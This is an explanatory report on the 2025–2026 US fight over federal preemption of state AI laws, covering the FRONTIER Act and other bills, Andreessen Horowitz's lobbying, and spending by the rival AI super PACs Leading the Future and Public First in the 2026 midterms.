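On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework outlining the draft law that the order had called for. It asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and broad preemption of state AI laws. Kate Ackley interviewed lobbyists and critics about it for Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026). Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called it "a hollow document" whose only binding provision was the one the companies wanted most. Some industry lobbyists doubted that the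 framework would get far. Joel Richard, whose clients include Apple, said it brought AI legislation no closer that year, because Republicans disagreed among themselves, and with Democrats, about who should be liable for harm. But Blackburn welcomed the framework and said she looked forward to working on it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that state legislators were less pleased. The plan conflicted with laws in both Democratic and Republican states.

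According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), the administration tried to win support in June by offering Congress a deal. If Congress blocked state AI laws, the administration would back an online safety bill for children, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice and likeness. The NO FAKES Act addressed the worry Blackburn had raised on behalf of Tennessee's musicians, but free speech groups objected to the deal.

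In the House that month, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a more serious compromise, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it would have let states regulate how people use AI after its release and enforce general laws on civil rights, privacy, labor and copyright, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The sponsors argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines," which is a better argument for preemption than the one about paperwork.

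Even so, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it preempted too much. The sponsors narrowed the preemption and in July introduced the FRONTIER Act, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It would require large developers to publish safety plans, submit to annual audits and report serious incidents, and it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors aimed this clause at safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the bill would replace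 some of the states' strongest AI laws with federal rules on the same subjects.

After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to set a floor, overriding only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin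 and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

In June 2025 the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Birnbaum and Seddiq that some version of the moratorium would "likely become a mainstay in any serious AI legislation." His prediction held for about a year. A federal floor gives companies little of what they asked for, because any state may go further and a developer could still face fifty different rules. It would also create a new dispute over whether a given state law is more protective than the federal one.

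As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that preempts state AI regulation. The original FRONTIER Act, which includes a clause against state safety laws, has been in committee since July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). It and any other bill that hasn't passed will expire with the current Congress in January, and sponsors will have to start again with a Democratic majority in the House.

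## Andreessen Horowitz, its opponents and the money on each side

During the fight over the moratorium, most AI companies let trade associations speak for them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was more open about what it wanted. In February 2026, Birnbaum and Seddiq published an investigation of the firm's influence in Washington.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the web browser company Netscape, and Ben Horowitz started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2009. It raises money from investors and buys stakes in young companies, hoping that a few will become enormously valuable. People in the industry call it a16z because its name has 16 letters between the first "a" and the final "z".

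In Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (February 10, 2026), Birnbaum and Seddiq called Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) "a hidden hand steering artificial intelligence policy in Washington." They reported that top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides regularly call a16z before anyone else outside government when they consider a step that could affect technology companies' AI plans. The calls go to Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. He spent more than a decade on Capitol Hill and was deputy staff director of the House Financial Services Committee, according to a16z's *Collin McCune*.

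### The first outside call

Birnbaum and Seddiq attributed this claim to unnamed current and former aides in the White House and Congress. One former White House official went further, saying that a16z could in effect veto almost any AI proposal. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that Trump and his advisers listen to business leaders but that only the president has a veto. McCune also said that Trump alone makes the administration's AI policy.

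Both men were responding to the claim that the firm has a veto, and neither disputed who gets the first call. The evidence for the first call is also stronger, because it comes from several people in two branches of government, while the veto claim comes from one person. The article names no White House proposal that was dropped because the firm objected, and officials who already disliked regulation might have dropped such proposals anyway.

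The article's most detailed example is the attempt in late 2025 to block state AI laws through the defense bill. A senior Republican aide said McCune was the first person outside government to get a call when Republicans were weighing the idea. He backed it at once and helped coordinate among David Sacks at the White House, Steve Scalise in the House and Ted Cruz in the Senate. After the attempt failed, a16z helped the administration draft Trump's executive order against state AI laws, according to a person close to the White House.

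The order echoed a legal argument the firm had been promoting. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not unduly burden that trade even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant commerce clause. The firm argues that it leaves states no right to regulate a national market in AI, which would give the industry preemption without a vote in Congress.

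The shared argument makes it more plausible that the firm influenced the order, but OpenAI and Google had also lobbied for one. The defense bill also shows how little an early phone call can achieve, since the support of Sacks, Scalise and Cruz did not persuade the committees that controlled the bill.

Birnbaum and Seddiq also found that a16z had irritated some of its allies. Microsoft and Amazon had told lawmakers they were willing to compromise on federal AI standards, while a16z rejected any proposal for major new rules on AI development. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, said that large companies can accept such compromises because they have lawyers and compliance budgets, but that a few founders in a garage can't.

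### Personal access and lobbying money

Andreessen used to give to Democrats, including Barack Obama's first presidential campaign. Birnbaum and Seddiq wrote that he moved to the Republicans because of the Biden administration's stricter approach to cryptocurrency and technology mergers. In 2024 he gave $2.5 million to support Trump's campaign and then had several long meetings with him at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. People close to the White House said the two often discuss technology policy by phone.

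He approaches Congress indirectly, hosting private dinners for members at fashionable Washington restaurants, where he likes to talk about philosophy and avoids asking for anything specific. At a two-hour dinner with the Republican senators Eric Schmitt and Mike Lee, he mostly discussed books and podcasts about AI, according to a person familiar with the evening. Such a dinner may have little effect, although a senator who has enjoyed the host's company is presumably more likely to take McCune's call.

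The firm also has ties to the administration. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was a partner at a16z before he joined the government, and Sacks met often with its lobbying team. Whether or not Sacks or Krishnan did the firm any favors, congressional aides believed it was close to both men, which made them more willing to deal with its lobbyists. Andreessen and his partner Chris Dixon have also courted moderate Democrats, attending a policy conference on AI and cryptocurrency with several House members in the spring of 2025.

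Money explains less of this than one might expect. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) registered to lobby in 2023, at first on cryptocurrency and defense purchasing. It spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in 2025, double its 2024 figure and far more than rival venture firms such as Sequoia Capital, but modest next to what leading AI companies spent. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 61 percent in a year. That implies they spent roughly $4.7 million in the same quarter of 2025, an average of about $1.6 million each, compared with a16z's average of less than $0.9 million a quarter that year.

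The three companies have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, around half of it in 2026. That total excludes Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, whose disclosures cover much more than AI.

### Speaking for startups

Andreessen and Horowitz call their program the "Little Tech Agenda." In the podcast episode *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025), the firm's heads of AI policy and government affairs argued that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. On this view, someone who uses a model to commit fraud should answer for it, but a programmer should not need permission to build a general-purpose tool. The two also wanted to protect open-source AI, which others can download and modify.

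The firm argues against state laws on the basis of cost. Andreessen wrote on X in November 2025 that "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group hostile to him, quoted the post. McCune has also made an argument about national power, writing in August 2025 that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI" (Fortune, 2025).

Compliance is harder for small companies, but lawmakers can exempt them, as SB 1047 would have done. Punishing misuse does little to address the concerns of people who fear a catastrophe, because they want developers to find dangerous capabilities before anyone can use them.

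Critics doubt that a16z speaks for small companies. Birnbaum and Seddiq reported that it owns stakes in SpaceX, Airbnb and the defense company Anduril, and that it has invested in ten of the world's fifteen most valuable venture-backed private companies. It also makes money when large technology companies buy startups in its portfolio. Unlike the smaller firms that bought ads for the antitrust bills of 2022, a16z has not lobbied for antitrust action against the largest companies. It has a real interest in startups because it owns stakes in so many, but it benefits when they grow very large or sell to a company that already is. Founders who want to keep a small company independent might prefer a different policy.

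Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was trying to pass an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, and had already agreed that its strictest provisions should apply only to the largest developers. He asked Andreessen Horowitz's policy team how the bill should define small, medium and large developers. According to Bores, the firm suggested counting a developer as small if it earned no more than $50 billion a year from AI products, a limit he said would exempt practically every company in the world.

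Bores is the source for this story, and he had reason to dislike the firm, whose founders were by then funding a campaign against him. He may also have exaggerated slightly. Google earns far more than $50 billion a year from products that contain AI, such as its search engine, so the effect would have depended on what the bill counted as AI revenue. Even so, no startup needs a limit near that high. If Bores described the suggestion accurately, a rule meant for startups would have protected OpenAI, in which a16z holds a stake.

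The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that a16z helped set up, spent more than $350,000 in New York opposing AI safety legislation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much weaker version of Bores's bill. Other technology companies had also lobbied her, so the changes can't be attributed to a16z alone.

In mid-December 2025 the firm published its own plan for a federal law, and two congressional aides told Birnbaum and Seddiq that key Republicans were treating it as a starting point. The plan would require developers to disclose some information about their models, including intended uses, and would otherwise focus on people who misuse AI. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposes a16z on state laws, said the required disclosures were very basic. By July, three House Republicans were sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which went well beyond the firm's plan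 by including annual audits of large developers.

### Rival events in one week

Birnbaum and Seddiq reported *AI schism grips Washington as Tech, Labor vie for upper hand* from several AI events around Washington in late March 2026, days after the White House released its framework for a federal AI law. More than 1,000 people attended the invitation-only Hill and Valley Forum, where speakers praised Trump and discussed how to stay ahead of China. OpenAI and Google were among the forum's funders. Two days later, the AFL-CIO, the union federation, gathered labor leaders and a few lawmakers in a hotel ballroom to discuss how to resist the loss of jobs to AI.

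Liz Shuler, the federation's president, said technology companies were "basically running our government." Her claim gained some support that week when Trump named Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a new presidential council on technology. Sacks, who had just given up his post as AI czar, was to co-chair it. Advisory councils don't make law, but the appointment gave Andreessen a formal role in addition to his phone calls.

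The article describes the two camps more than it tests which had more power. Birnbaum and Seddiq found that the camps agreed on one point, that the federal government should set a national standard for AI, but differed on whether it should speed AI up or make it safer. Members of Congress at the events acknowledged that the public was more worried than ever, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who spoke at two of the industry's gatherings, urged his hosts to explain the benefits better. Sacks predicted that Congress could pass a bipartisan AI law within months, but it has not done so. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, skipped the events and suggested that congressional staff would learn more by "staying home and using AI."

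### Leading the Future and Public First

The largest sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports light regulation and a national standard overriding state laws, started in August 2025. It aimed to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that a16z had also helped fund. In 2024, Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars opposing candidates it considered hostile and supporting friendly ones in both parties. A super PAC can also influence legislators without spending in their districts, if they fear it might target them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI safety group, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that everyone he spoke to knew about Leading the Future's $100 million and feared becoming its target.

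Birnbaum and Seddiq put Andreessen and Horowitz's contribution at $50 million, half of the total. Campaign filings from eleven days earlier showed only $12.5 million from each man (Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul*, 2026). The next filings, in April, showed a further $25 million (Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million*, 2026). Their February figure was therefore right, though it must have included money that the founders had promised or had given since the new year. Sludge (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. By April the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

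Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* cited a New York Times analysis that put the firm's political giving for the 2026 elections at more than $115.5 million. That total covers much more than AI.

Public First, a network that supports stronger safeguards, is on the other side. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Birnbaum covered the company's first gift in an article that the Spokane newspaper The Spokesman-Review ran in February 2026 under the headline *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. The headline is misleading because the money went to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to several super PACs, and Anthropic (2026) stated in July, when it gave another $20 million, that neither donation could be used to influence an election. The donations could still help campaigns indirectly, because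 a group that uses Anthropic's money for policy work has more left from other donors to spend on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million, and the company set up an employee-funded committee that can donate to candidates directly.

Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Only a quarter of that had come from Anthropic. The group doesn't disclose its donors, so the public can't tell who gave most of the rest. That is awkward for an organization whose main backer wants AI companies to be more transparent. Leading the Future is more open about its funding because it has to name its donors.

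By late June, groups focused on safety had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, and groups allied with Leading the Future had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). That is at odds with what Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that favors regulation, told POGO in October: "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." The two networks agree on some issues, such as protecting children online. Molly White, a writer who tracks the industry's political spending, said their rivalry "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic may believe in the rules it supports and also expect to cope with them better than its competitors would.

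### The 2026 elections

Bores's run for Congress in Manhattan became the main test of both networks. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, put the two networks' combined spending on that primary at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million on all the year's primaries.

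Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent $8 million and defeated a legislator who had written a law it disliked, but the winner was no friendlier to its views. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores and lost. State legislators could conclude that writing an AI safety bill may draw expensive attacks, or that it may draw even more money in their support.

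Both networks then spent much less. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers. Leading the Future may also have preferred safe seats from the start, since backing a candidate who is sure to win is a cheap way to gain an ally in Congress.

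Its largest bet on a competitive race in November was the $4.8 million that two of its affiliates spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans in close races lost even with an AI network's support, including those backed by Public First. Democrats did well generally that year, and Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers had helped them in key races. The defeats are therefore weak evidence of how well either network chose its candidates or made its ads.

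*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. AI groups accounted for only $79 million of the combined spending, so the result is mainly about crypto, but it still matters to a16z, which also helped fund Fairshake. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). In 2024 Fairshake took credit for removing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. He ran again in 2026 and won, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out.
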